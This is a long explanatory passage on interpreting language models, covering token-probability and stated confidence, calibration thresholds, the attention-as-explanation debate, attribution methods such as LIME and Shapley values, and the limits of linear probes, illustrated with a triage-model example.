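A model that writes text has no fixed list of answers, but it assigns a probability to each token. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36. Longer answers get lower values just because they contain more tokens, so researchers often take the geometric mean, which here is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. Software usually gets the same result by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. When a model writes out its reasoning before the answer, developers must also decide which tokens to count. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) notes that the score can come from the final answer, the reasoning or both.

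A token probability measures how likely a particular wording is. If a model splits its probability evenly between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", each has a low score even though all the probability is on the same diagnosis.

Users usually see a stated figure such as "I am 80% sure", a hedge or a refusal rather than token probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these signals are not interchangeable, because a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its statements are badly calibrated, or the reverse.

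### Stated confidence against internal probability

Small models tend to give very high confidence whatever they answer. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models of 3 to 9 billion parameters trained to follow instructions gave near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

Internal scores aren't always better than stated confidence, and the comparison depends heavily on how researchers make it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and measured the probability of the answer's tokens after different prompts. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and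 a probability.

The change also affected how the token score ranked the answers. Its AUROC was 0.568 with the bare question and 0.757 with the original prompt. Stated confidence, at 0.702 throughout, was therefore better than the token score at separating right answers from wrong ones with the bare question, but worse with the original prompt. Stated confidence was less well calibrated on average with either prompt, with an ECE of 0.433 against about 0.31 for the token score, but the better-calibrated score changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. These results cover short answers in English, given without reasoning beforehand.

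Kim and Kang also gave the models answers to rate. A correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one from another model. Replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the dataset's standard form raised confidence by 0.114, about twice as much. The models also gave slightly more confidence to their own wrong answers than to other models' wrong answers.

In translation, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found no significant correlation between stated and internal confidence. Depending on the model, stated confidence was about as good as the internal measures at detecting wrong words, or better, so two scores can apparently be equally useful without measuring the same thing.

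A model's internal confidence and its stated confidence can also both be too high. In *VITAB-A*, Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave models a table, a question and the correct answer, and asked which cells supported it. When the table was in JSON, a text format for structured data, four models with about 4 billion parameters cited the right cells less than 1 percent of the time on average. Their internal confidence averaged 57 percent and their stated confidence 49 percent. Someone who used either number to decide which citations to trust would have accepted many wrong ones.

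Several researchers suspect that models hold better information about their own accuracy than they state. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a forecasting model's stated probabilities with those from a probe trained on its activations. Forecasts stated at 0.93 were right 70 percent of the time. The probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated probabilities. But the two were about equally good at ranking right forecasts above wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. A table that converted stated probabilities to observed accuracy, such as 0.93 to 0.70, might therefore have closed much of the calibration gap without access to the activations.

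Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, offer more direct evidence that a model's stated confidence is separate from its accuracy. In three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they looked for one direction in the activations that predicts how often the model answers a question correctly, and another that predicts its stated confidence. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04. They then added multiples of a confidence direction to the activations while the model rated its confidence without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, this moved one model's average stated confidence from 18 to 86 percent. Stated confidence can thus change a great deal while the model's ability to solve the problem stays the same.

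*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced a model's stated confidence to information that the model gathers from its answer and stores just after it, before anyone asks for a number. This information accounted for differences in stated confidence that token probabilities could not. Stated confidence can still match accuracy poorly, because the model may evaluate its answer as it writes but use unreliable standards. Even an excellent evaluation of an answer does not explain what produced it.

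### When to rely on the answer

A score that gives no reasons can still help a person decide when to trust a model. In the example with 100 triage decisions, 26 percent are wrong overall, but if a nurse reviews the 40 with the lower score, 20 percent of the remaining 60 are wrong. Delaunay's 4-billion-parameter model did far better. It made about 6 errors in 300 triage cases and almost always gave them a lower top probability than its right answers, so a doctor who reviewed only the least confident tenth would have caught nearly all of them. The doctor would still have had to work out what was wrong in each case.

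The choice of score matters here too. On the trap pairs, the smallest model's top probability had an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.589 for the returned "confidence". One likely reason is that "contradicts" and "leaves open" both counted as the same correct answer, "does not imply". If a model split its probability between those two, its confidence would be low even if it gave almost no probability to the first sentence implying the second.

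A useful ranking also needs a sensible threshold. Delaunay tested the models as filters for prompt injection, which is text written to override an AI system's instructions. The smallest model was good at ranking attacks above harmless requests, with an AUROC of 0.933, but at the default threshold of 0.5 it caught only 9.6 percent of the attacks. A lower threshold would have caught more but also caused more false alarms.

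Choosing that threshold requires cases with known answers from the place where the model will work. Kim and Kang advise setting it with the same prompt the model will use there, since a cut-off chosen for scores that average 0.149 would not suit scores that average 0.732. The mix of cases also matters. Delaunay's triage set contained equal numbers of immediate, urgent and non-urgent patients, but in real emergency departments a much smaller share of patients need immediate care. A hospital would have to recheck the calibration on its own patients before relying on a score of 0.9.

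## Do attention weights and attribution scores show what the model relied on?

Each attention weight or attribution score belongs to a particular word in the patient's note, whereas the triage model's confidence of 0.632 doesn't refer to anything in the note. Shading "seizing" darker than the other words therefore looks much more like giving a reason than a confidence score does. Anyone who can run the model can also change the word and see how the output changes.

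### How a model computes an attention weight

In a transformer, the attention step computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It gets them by multiplying the token's current vector by three tables of trained weights. To update a token, the model compares its query with the tokens' keys and blends the tokens' values according to how well the keys match. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, give the formula:

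- output = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and *d* is the number of entries in a query. The dot product of a query and a key tends to be larger when the two vectors point in similar directions. Dividing by √*d* stops these products from growing just because the vectors have more entries.

Suppose the results for "patient", "seizing" and "the" are 1, 2 and 0. Softmax turns them into attention weights of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, so the value of "seizing" gets 67 percent of the weight in the blend. The weights are positive and add up to one, so they look like shares of responsibility for the answer. Atakishiyev and colleagues write that attention helped identify how salient each word is for a prediction.

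But the model multiplies each weight by a value vector, so the weight alone doesn't determine how much a word contributes. Suppose only one entry in each value vector affects the triage decision, and that entry is 5 for "patient" and 0 for "seizing". "Patient" then contributes 0.24 × 5 = 1.2, and "seizing" contributes nothing despite having the largest weight. A word's position also doesn't reliably show where information came from, because after the first layer the vector for "patient" already contains information from other words, perhaps including "seizing".

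### The dispute of 2019

Researchers had often presented attention weights as explanations without testing whether they were. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly on recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word. The networks they tested had a single attention step before the answer. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

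They ranked words by attention, by gradient, and by leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time. They then measured how well the attention ranking agreed with the other two using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, τ between attention and the gradient averaged 0.37. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it averaged 0.08 for one topic and 0.13 for the other. The gradient and leave-one-out rankings agreed with each other noticeably better than either did with attention.

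Attention did better in a simpler network that processes each word separately before averaging, where τ on film reviews rose to about 0.65. This is probably because each vector in this network contains information about only one word, so attention to a position is attention to the word there.

Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of trained networks, and nothing else, to see whether the predictions would change. In one negative review, which included the phrase "what a waste of time", the network's attention was highest on "waste". Very different weights, concentrated on "was", gave the same score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the score by only 0.006. They concluded that "waste" and "was" couldn't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one would be misleading.

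Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on agreement but not those on altered weights. They argued that people use attention as one explanation among several, so a second explanation doesn't refute the first. The average film review in the data had 179 words, each with its own weight. The network reduces these weights to a single score, so many different sets would unsurprisingly give the same result. Jain and Wallace had also chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them by itself.

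Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the networks needed learned attention. They trained versions that gave every word the same weight and compared their F1 scores with those of the original networks. Missed cases and false alarms both lower F1, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. On news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. If a network can do without learned attention, altering that attention can't show much about whether it explains the network's decisions. On hospital records of patients with and without diabetes, F1 fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706.

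They then trained whole networks to give the same predictions as the originals with attention as different as possible. This worked on the classification tasks, though the differences were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. They also gave the attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately from its neighbours. On the diabetes records, this network had an F1 of 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the deliberately different ones and 0.404 with equal weights. On the anaemia records, though, the deliberately different weights worked as well as the original ones (0.932 against 0.931).

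The last test shows that attention weights can contain useful information about which words matter for a task, but not that the original network's prediction depended on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves describe the kind of importance they found as independent of the model. The retraining benchmark ROAR has the same weakness.

Jain and Wallace forced attention onto "was" and showed that the network could have reached its score by another route. Their experiment doesn't rule out that the original score depended on "waste".

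Later papers raised doubts about both sides' experiments. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objected that a network trained to copy another's predictions also has to copy its mistakes, which pushes it towards similar attention. The paper added that researchers can't tell whether very different weights are a good or bad alternative unless they know which explanations are plausible for the text. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same kind of training on question answering and on judging whether one sentence implies another. The training didn't produce different attention patterns there, so how easily attention can vary seems to depend on the task.

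### What happens when researchers change attention

A practical lesson from the dispute is to change a component and measure the output. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes two main ways to do this. Ablation sets an activation to zero or to an average, and patching replaces it with the activation from a different input. The survey calls these methods the gold standard for finding the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, but they require a lot of computation. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), exact results require a separate run of the model for every component, and faster methods only approximate them.

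A change in attention is not enough evidence by itself of what the model relied on. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) tests a method designed to alter attention, so it also compares the model's output each time it measures attention. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, Serrano and Smith found in 2019 that removing highly attended words often made little difference, while removing words with low attention sometimes did serious damage.

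Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested the link between attention and behaviour in four language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. Each layer of these models runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, and each model has between 144 and 768 heads across its layers. Every pair of tokens has one attention weight per head, so anyone who displays a single number has to select or average the weights.

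Dangal and Shakya tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model use earlier text because of the attention they receive. If so, more attention to these tokens should help the model further. They added a constant to the tokens' scores before the softmax, in every layer and head. With the largest constant, average attention to the tokens rose by 16 to 24 percent in the models with reported figures.

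The predicted improvement mostly did not appear. GPT-2 and a LLaMA model with about 1 billion parameters did not improve significantly. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances between tokens but got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net change of about zero. The largest model, LLaMA-3B, got worse by up to 5 points, though this result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does without determining it, and that these tokens matter because of the information the model has stored at their positions.

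Their results count against the idea that more attention means a more useful contribution. They don't show that attention has no effect, since making a result worse is also an effect. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions apart, while many of the disappointing results are for tokens 40 to 90 positions apart. All four models are small and lack the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, so larger systems may behave differently.

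Their own figures undercut one of their supporting arguments. They say that how quickly attention fades with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves a fact. Their main evidence is that, at a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three false ones in 84 percent of trials, compared with 58.5 percent for the smaller LLaMA. But attention had also faded less in OPT-1.3B, by 82 percent against 90 percent, so a prediction based on attention would have correctly picked the better model.

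In a smaller experiment, *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of text inserted into the same model's context, using 36 matched cases to measure attention. The text that received the most attention had no effect on how often the model gave up, and the only text that had an effect received less attention. Attention was measured in a single layer, so another layer might have shown a different order.

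### Five ways to score a word

Attribution methods avoid the problem with attention weights because they measure the model's output rather than an intermediate step. However, different methods can still give different scores for the same prediction.

Suppose a triage model gives a note a score of 0.9 for "immediate" if it contains "seizing", "unresponsive" or both, and 0.1 otherwise. One patient's note contains both words. Leave-one-out deletes one word at a time and subtracts the new score from the original. When either of these words is deleted, the other is still there, so both words get a result of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

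Gradients concern tiny changes, so they need inputs that can change gradually. Language models already turn words into vectors of numbers, which can. To keep the arithmetic simple, let *a* and *b* measure how strongly the two words are present, from 0 to 1:

- score = 0.9 − 0.8 × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

The gradient for the first word is 0.8 × (1 − *b*). In the actual note *b* is 1, so the gradient is 0. The gradient for the second word is also 0.

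Integrated Gradients also uses gradients, but it takes them along a path from a baseline to the actual input. It then multiplies their average by the amount the input has changed:

- attribution = (input − baseline) × average gradient along the path

From a baseline of *a* = *b* = 0, the inputs for both words increase together to 1. The gradient for each starts at 0.8 and falls steadily to 0. At four evenly spaced points it is 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which averages 0.4. Each input changes by 1, so each word's attribution is also 0.4.

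LIME makes copies of the text with random words missing and records the model's score for each. It then fits a simple formula that adds a fixed amount for each word present, counting copies more if they are closer to the original. Here the note has only four possible versions. If all four count equally, the best-fitting formula gives each word 0.4. For the same model, each word gets 0.16 if the original counts fully, each version with one word counts half, and the version with neither counts a tenth.

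The Shapley method asks how much a word adds when words join the note one at a time, and averages over every order. If "seizing" comes first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9. If it comes second, it adds nothing. The average is (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4, and "unresponsive" also gets 0.4. For *d* words, where *v*(*S*) is the score with only the words in set *S* present, the attribution of word *j* is:

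- φ(*j*) = sum over all sets *S* without *j* of |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! × [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before *j*. A 20-word note has more than a million combinations of words, so software usually estimates the Shapley values from a sample. KernelSHAP, a common program for this, fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the estimates approach the Shapley values.

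Suppose instead that the score is 0.9 if both words are present and 0.1 otherwise. For the gradient methods, the formula becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × *a* × *b*.

| Method | Either word suffices | Both words necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| LIME (unequal weights above) | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Shapley | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When either word is enough, a reader may take the leave-one-out score of 0 to mean that neither word mattered, or take the Shapley value of 0.4 to mean that removing "seizing" would lower the score by 0.4. Neither number shows that either word would be enough, and the Shapley values stay the same when both words are necessary. A reader with both sets of numbers could tell these two rules apart, but could also see the rule directly from the model's four scores, without any attribution.

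The methods also disagree on real models. In Delaunay's invented case of a patient who has been seizing for over five minutes, all of them ranked "seizing" highest. But "emergency", from the phrase "presents to the emergency department", scored 0.03 with leave-one-out, 0.10 with LIME and 0.22 with KernelSHAP. In the same note, a relative "insists that the patient be seen first". "Insists" scored −0.01 with LIME and 0.05 with KernelSHAP, so a nurse who wondered whether the relative had influenced the decision would get different answers from the two methods.

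### Attributions for a planted rule

Delaunay planted rules in the decision models' instructions so that attributions could be compared with a known answer. A model had to classify a routine note as "immediate" if the note contained an arbitrary code word such as "velvet". Some rules applied if any one of two or three code words appeared, and others applied only if two appeared together. The smallest model followed only about a third of the rules, while the four larger ones followed between 88 and 97 percent. Delaunay tested attributions only on the four models with up to 9 billion parameters, and only in cases where the model had followed the rule.

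When either of two code words was enough, the two top-ranked words were code words 71 percent of the time with leave-one-out, 89 percent with LIME and 100 percent with KernelSHAP. When any of three was enough, the figures for the top three words were 64, 57 and 100 percent. KernelSHAP was therefore very good at finding the code words, but readers couldn't tell from its Shapley values whether the words were interchangeable or both necessary.

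Distinguishing the rules takes a further calculation for each pair of words:

- interaction = score with both − score with the first only − score with the second only + score with neither

For the two triage words, this gives 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 when either suffices, and 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8 when both are necessary. A negative result means the words can replace each other. The Shapley interaction index averages this calculation over different combinations of the other words. Delaunay computed it twice, once from the model's probabilities and once from their log-odds (the logit scale).

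| Planted rule | Cases | Rule recovered from probabilities | Rule recovered from log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 28 | 82.1% | 100% |
| Any of three words | 28 | 57.1% | 89.3% |
| Both of two words | 26 | 100% | 92.0% |

Probabilities did worst when any of three words was enough. One code word already brings the probability close to 1, where differences are easier to see in log-odds. Log-odds also magnify differences near 0, so irrelevant variations in a tiny probability can look large. That probably explains their slightly worse result for rules that required two words. But there were only 26 cases, so the gap between 100 and 92 percent is about two cases.

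### Checks and limits without a known answer

People rarely have a planted rule to check against for the decisions they care about. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a weaker check that doesn't need one in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one test, which Leavitt and Morcos cite, they reset the weights to random values in stages, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. An attribution that depends on what the model learned should change in both tests.

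Maps from plain gradients changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals as it works back through the network, changed very little. A method that fails this check can't show what a trained model relied on, even if its maps look sensible. Passing is much weaker evidence that a method can show this. For example, leave-one-out should pass because it responds to changes in the model, but it still gives both words a score of 0 when either one would be enough.

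Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit on methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output at the baseline. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each. If the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet, the attributions can be no better than random guessing for working out how the model behaves.

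A model with a single input shows how this can happen. Suppose its urgency score is 0.1 at a baseline heart rate of 70 beats per minute and 0.9 for a patient with a heart rate of 130. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.8. But the score could still be rising at 130, or it could have peaked at 120 and be falling. The attribution is 0.8 either way, so a doctor can't use it to work out whether a slightly slower heart rate would raise or lower the score. The doctor could find out by running the model again at 125.

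The theorems show that such methods can fail, not that they fail on every model or for every question. KernelSHAP found all the interchangeable code words in Delaunay's test, which measured which words mattered when the software removed them completely. That is close to what a Shapley value measures. The doctor's question is different because it concerns a small change from the patient's actual heart rate. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, because running the model on the relevant inputs can then do better than many complicated attribution methods.

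### Same decision, different attributions

Two models can also make the same decision but have different attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares five models on 24 datasets, including medical, financial and criminal justice records. Four are based on decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no splits. The fifth is logistic regression, a linear model that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For cases where all five gave the same answer, Thackshanaramana calculated each model's Shapley values and compared how they ranked the features.

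The rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was below 0.5 in 35.4 percent of the 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models but 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. For defendants whom both types of model labelled as likely to reoffend, the main factor was prior convictions in a tree-based model (38 percent) and age in logistic regression (42 percent).

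Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations between the explanations of all pairs of models that agree on a case. If the average is above 0.7, an institution could report the explanation with confidence. Between 0.5 and 0.7, it should call the explanation tentative, and below 0.5 it should not present any single explanation as definitive. When one model was left out, its explanation agreed with the others' in 89.2 percent of cases above 0.7 and 34.1 percent of cases below 0.5. The thresholds come from the same datasets as this test, and Thackshanaramana calls the method a heuristic without formal guarantees.

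The disagreement suggests that the models themselves differ, not that the attributions failed. The models were equivalent only in giving the same label. One could give a defendant a 55 percent risk and another 95 percent, and both would count as predicting "high risk". Their average accuracy also differed slightly, at 79.2 percent for logistic regression and 81.8 to 82.7 percent for the tree-based models. Thackshanaramana's own proof relies on the fact that Shapley values depend only on a model's outputs and the distribution of the features, so two models with the same output for every possible input would have the same Shapley values.

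Some of the gap may come from the software, because one program calculated exact values for the tree-based models and another estimated them for logistic regression. The estimates varied little between runs, but rerunning them can't reveal a consistent difference between the two programs. Another control compared the attributions of XGBoost, one of the tree-based models, with those of a second copy trained from a different random seed, and found a correlation of exactly 1. XGBoost's default settings use almost no randomness, so the two copies were probably the same model. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much attributions vary between models trained separately.

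When two models work differently, faithful attributions should disagree. For example, the two calibrated triage models both return 0.9 for the same patient, the first because of very low blood pressure and the second because the family is worried. Compared with a patient who has neither, blood pressure gets a Shapley value of 0.8 in the first model, and the family's worry gets 0.8 in the second. Agreement between the attributions would be low, so under the proposed threshold a hospital would withhold the explanation that reveals the second model's shortcut. If every model used the same shortcut, agreement would be high and the hospital would report the explanation with confidence.

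The threshold suits claims about reoffending itself, rather than about one model's decision. If someone uses attributions to argue that age is an important cause of reoffending, or even a good predictor of it, they should worry if another accurate model relies on prior convictions instead. But a defendant who asks why *this* model returned a high score needs this model's attributions, whatever other models rely on.

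### The question an attribution answers

The best defence of attributions is that each method measures something precise, provided that the user states the baseline and the output. For the note with two interchangeable words, the Shapley value of "seizing" is how much it raises the probability of "immediate", averaged over both orders of adding the two words to a note that contains neither. That value is 0.4, or 2.2 on the logit scale. If the baseline note already contains "unresponsive", "seizing" adds 0. All three figures are correct, and they don't contradict each other because they measure different things.

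Shapley values are especially useful in a linear model, where Thackshanaramana derives them as the feature's weight multiplied by its difference from the average. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.01 to an applicant's score for every $1,000 of income. An applicant with $30,000 gets an attribution of −0.2 if the average applicant earns $50,000, but −0.4 when compared with approved applicants, who earn $70,000 on average. So a lender that uses Shapley values to give reasons in a refusal letter is also choosing whom to compare the applicant with. But because the weight never changes, the applicant can work out from either figure how an extra $10,000 would change the score. The heart-rate example shows why this isn't possible in general with a neural network.

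Attributions for language models can also indicate how removing words will affect a model's answer. On the triage notes, deleting the words that KernelSHAP ranked highest lowered the smallest model's probability for its answer by an average of 0.453, compared with 0.056 for randomly ranked words. The result of this test, called comprehensiveness, depends partly on how the software removes words. On ordinary sentence pairs, Delaunay measured 0.658 when the software deleted words and 0.584 when it replaced them with a placeholder. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar test to text that a model has written, removing the earlier parts with the highest attributions and measuring how much less probable a later part becomes.

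A nurse who sees "seizing: 0.27" beside a triage decision usually doesn't know the baseline or the scale, so the defence doesn't help much unless the display includes them. Even then, the nurse may want to know whether "clammy" would have been enough without "seizing", and finding out takes another run of the model. Attention weights also have a precise meaning. In the first example, 0.67 was the weight on the value of "seizing" in one blend, in one head of one layer. Using that weight to explain a triage decision requires evidence about everything the model does afterwards.

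## Does a probe reading or an active feature show that a concept drove the decision?

Attention weights and attributions are scores for particular words, but the reason for a decision may be a concept that a note can express in many ways. For example, the man with chest pressure may be in shock even though his note never uses that word. Probe readings and sparse autoencoder features are scores for concepts like this. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that research with probes between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of the information present in models' activations.

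Suppose a probe on the triage model returns 0.79 for "shock". Someone could use this number to support three different claims:

- **Decoding:** a probe can predict shock from the activations.
- **Validity:** the score measures shock, and not something that usually accompanies it.
- **Use:** the model relied on this information when it chose "immediate".

A probe's accuracy on labelled notes is direct evidence only about decoding. Validity and use need tests of their own.

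### How a probe turns an activation into a score

To train a probe for shock, a developer collects notes that people have labelled as describing shock or not. The developer runs each note through the model and saves the activation from one layer, either at a chosen token or averaged over all tokens. Without changing the model, the developer then uses a standard method such as logistic regression to fit a weight for each entry in the activation, so that the weighted sum is high for notes that describe shock and low for the others.

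- score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Suppose the activation has only three entries, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.8, 0.3 and 1, and *b* is −0.5. The score is 1.6 − 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.3. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + *e*^−score), turns this into 0.79.

The weights also define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. Raw scores have no common scale. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) measured toxicity scores of about 102.5 in one small language model and 0.43 in another. A sigmoid converts the raw score to a number between 0 and 1, but a developer has to check that number's calibration before treating a value such as 0.79 as a probability.

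Two probes can also be about equally accurate and use different information. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, varying only a penalty that keeps the weights small. Training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 percent. They then listed the 30 sparse autoencoder features with the most weight in each probe. The lists for the strongest penalty and for no penalty shared only 7 percent of their combined features. They concluded that "the features the probe relies on" had no clear meaning for probes of this kind, and used a method with no such penalty to set for their main experiment.

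### Does the accuracy come from the model or the probe?

A flexible probe with enough training data can learn almost any task from activations that preserve the input. Its accuracy may therefore reflect what the probe learned rather than how the model organises information. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags.

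Hewitt and Liang train probes on a control task, which assigns each word a random tag. The tags follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which tag goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
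| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes' accuracies in the first column are nearly equal, but the neural network could memorise arbitrary tags almost as well as it predicted real ones, so its 97.3 percent is weaker evidence about ELMo. The check can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

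Later papers disputed what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so a probe does best by memorising each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new probing method that reached 74.48 percent accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questioned the assumption that activations can't contain the information for a random task. That doubt seems fair, because an activation that identifies the word contains everything needed to look up its tag.

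Measuring selectivity still helps detect overly powerful probes. It doesn't show whether a probe measures the intended concept or whether the model uses that concept, and a simple linear probe can fail on both.

### When a score for service also measures food

Klein's *Decodability Is Not Validity* gives an example of two scores for restaurant service that are equally accurate, but one also rises when the reviewer likes the food. Klein calls the reviewer's opinion of the food a nuisance, meaning something other than the target that may be correlated with it. If *T* is 1 for good service and *N* is 1 for good food, the scores are *s*₁ = *T* and *s*₂ = *T* + 0.5*N*.

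| Service | Food | *s*₁ | *s*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good | Bad | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | Good | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 0 |

When the four kinds of review are equally common, *s*₂ averages 1.25 for good service and 0.25 for bad. An edit that changes only the opinion of the food therefore moves *s*₂ by 0.5, half the gap between those averages.

Klein measured the same fraction for real probes. For each task, Klein fitted 70 standard probes to activations from two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, at seven depths. In the main training data, the opinions of food and service agreed in 90 percent of reviews. Crowd workers had edited other reviews, and Klein kept the edits that two language models, used as judges, agreed had changed the opinion of the food but not of the service.

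On Qwen, nine probes were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one. Editing only the food opinion moved their service scores by 0.54 to 0.83 of the class gap. At the upper end, a reviewer who changed their mind only about the food would seem to have mostly changed their mind about the service too. On Gemma, the same edit moved the scores of eight equivalent probes by 0.25 to 0.63 of the gap. Editing the service opinion wouldn't have exposed the problem, because all of the most accurate probes responded strongly to that edit, whether or not they also responded to food.

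The effect came mainly from the probes' training data. Words such as "I" and "my" are about equally common in positive and negative product reviews. When Klein selected training reviews so that these words appeared with negative opinions 90 percent of the time, adding or removing them moved the sentiment score of equivalent probes on Qwen by 0.11 to 0.22. When the training data didn't have this correlation, the average shift mostly disappeared for product reviews and for biographies of surgeons and nurses. The shift fell less for restaurant reviews, where edits still moved individual scores in both directions.

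A developer can also choose a better probe without collecting new training data. Klein selected probes by their accuracy on conflicting cases, such as reviews that praise the food but criticise the service. Another option was a probe that first removes directions associated with the nuisance. The table shows the average shift on Qwen after editing only the nuisance, as a fraction of the class gap.

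| Target and nuisance | Most accurate probe | Best standard probe on conflicting cases | Best probe on conflicting cases, with removal allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Surgeon or nurse, gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Negative review, first-person words | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Negative review, negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

These choices reduce ordinary accuracy very little, by at most 0.012 AUROC on average, but they require someone to name the nuisance and label examples of it. A probe that passes the test for food could still respond to price or noise, so Klein treats passing as necessary evidence, not proof of validity.

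The exact size of the effect on restaurant reviews is uncertain because the two judges accepted only 41 percent of the food edits and agreed with each other only moderately. The shifts were larger when the rejected edits were included, so the judges' filtering didn't create the effect. Klein tested only linear probes on two models of similar size, and the strict finding of equal accuracy covers few probes on the restaurant reviews.

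Correlations in the data used for an audit can mislead in the same way. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin cancer classifier on images without an artificial microscope lens, then tested it on images in which the lens appeared increasingly often with melanoma. As the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the probe's score for the lens grew to as much as 12 percent of the total for 18 concepts, although the classifier stayed the same. Activations that carry information about melanoma also help a probe predict anything that accompanies melanoma in the test images.

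Rane and colleagues' alternative divides the variation in a layer's activations among the diagnosis and all the listed concepts at once. It attributed less than 1 percent of the variation to the lens in the last two layers. When two concepts overlap, it assigns their shared variation to the stronger one. This prevents many false alarms but could also hide a weaker shortcut that the model uses.

### Removing a concept from the activations

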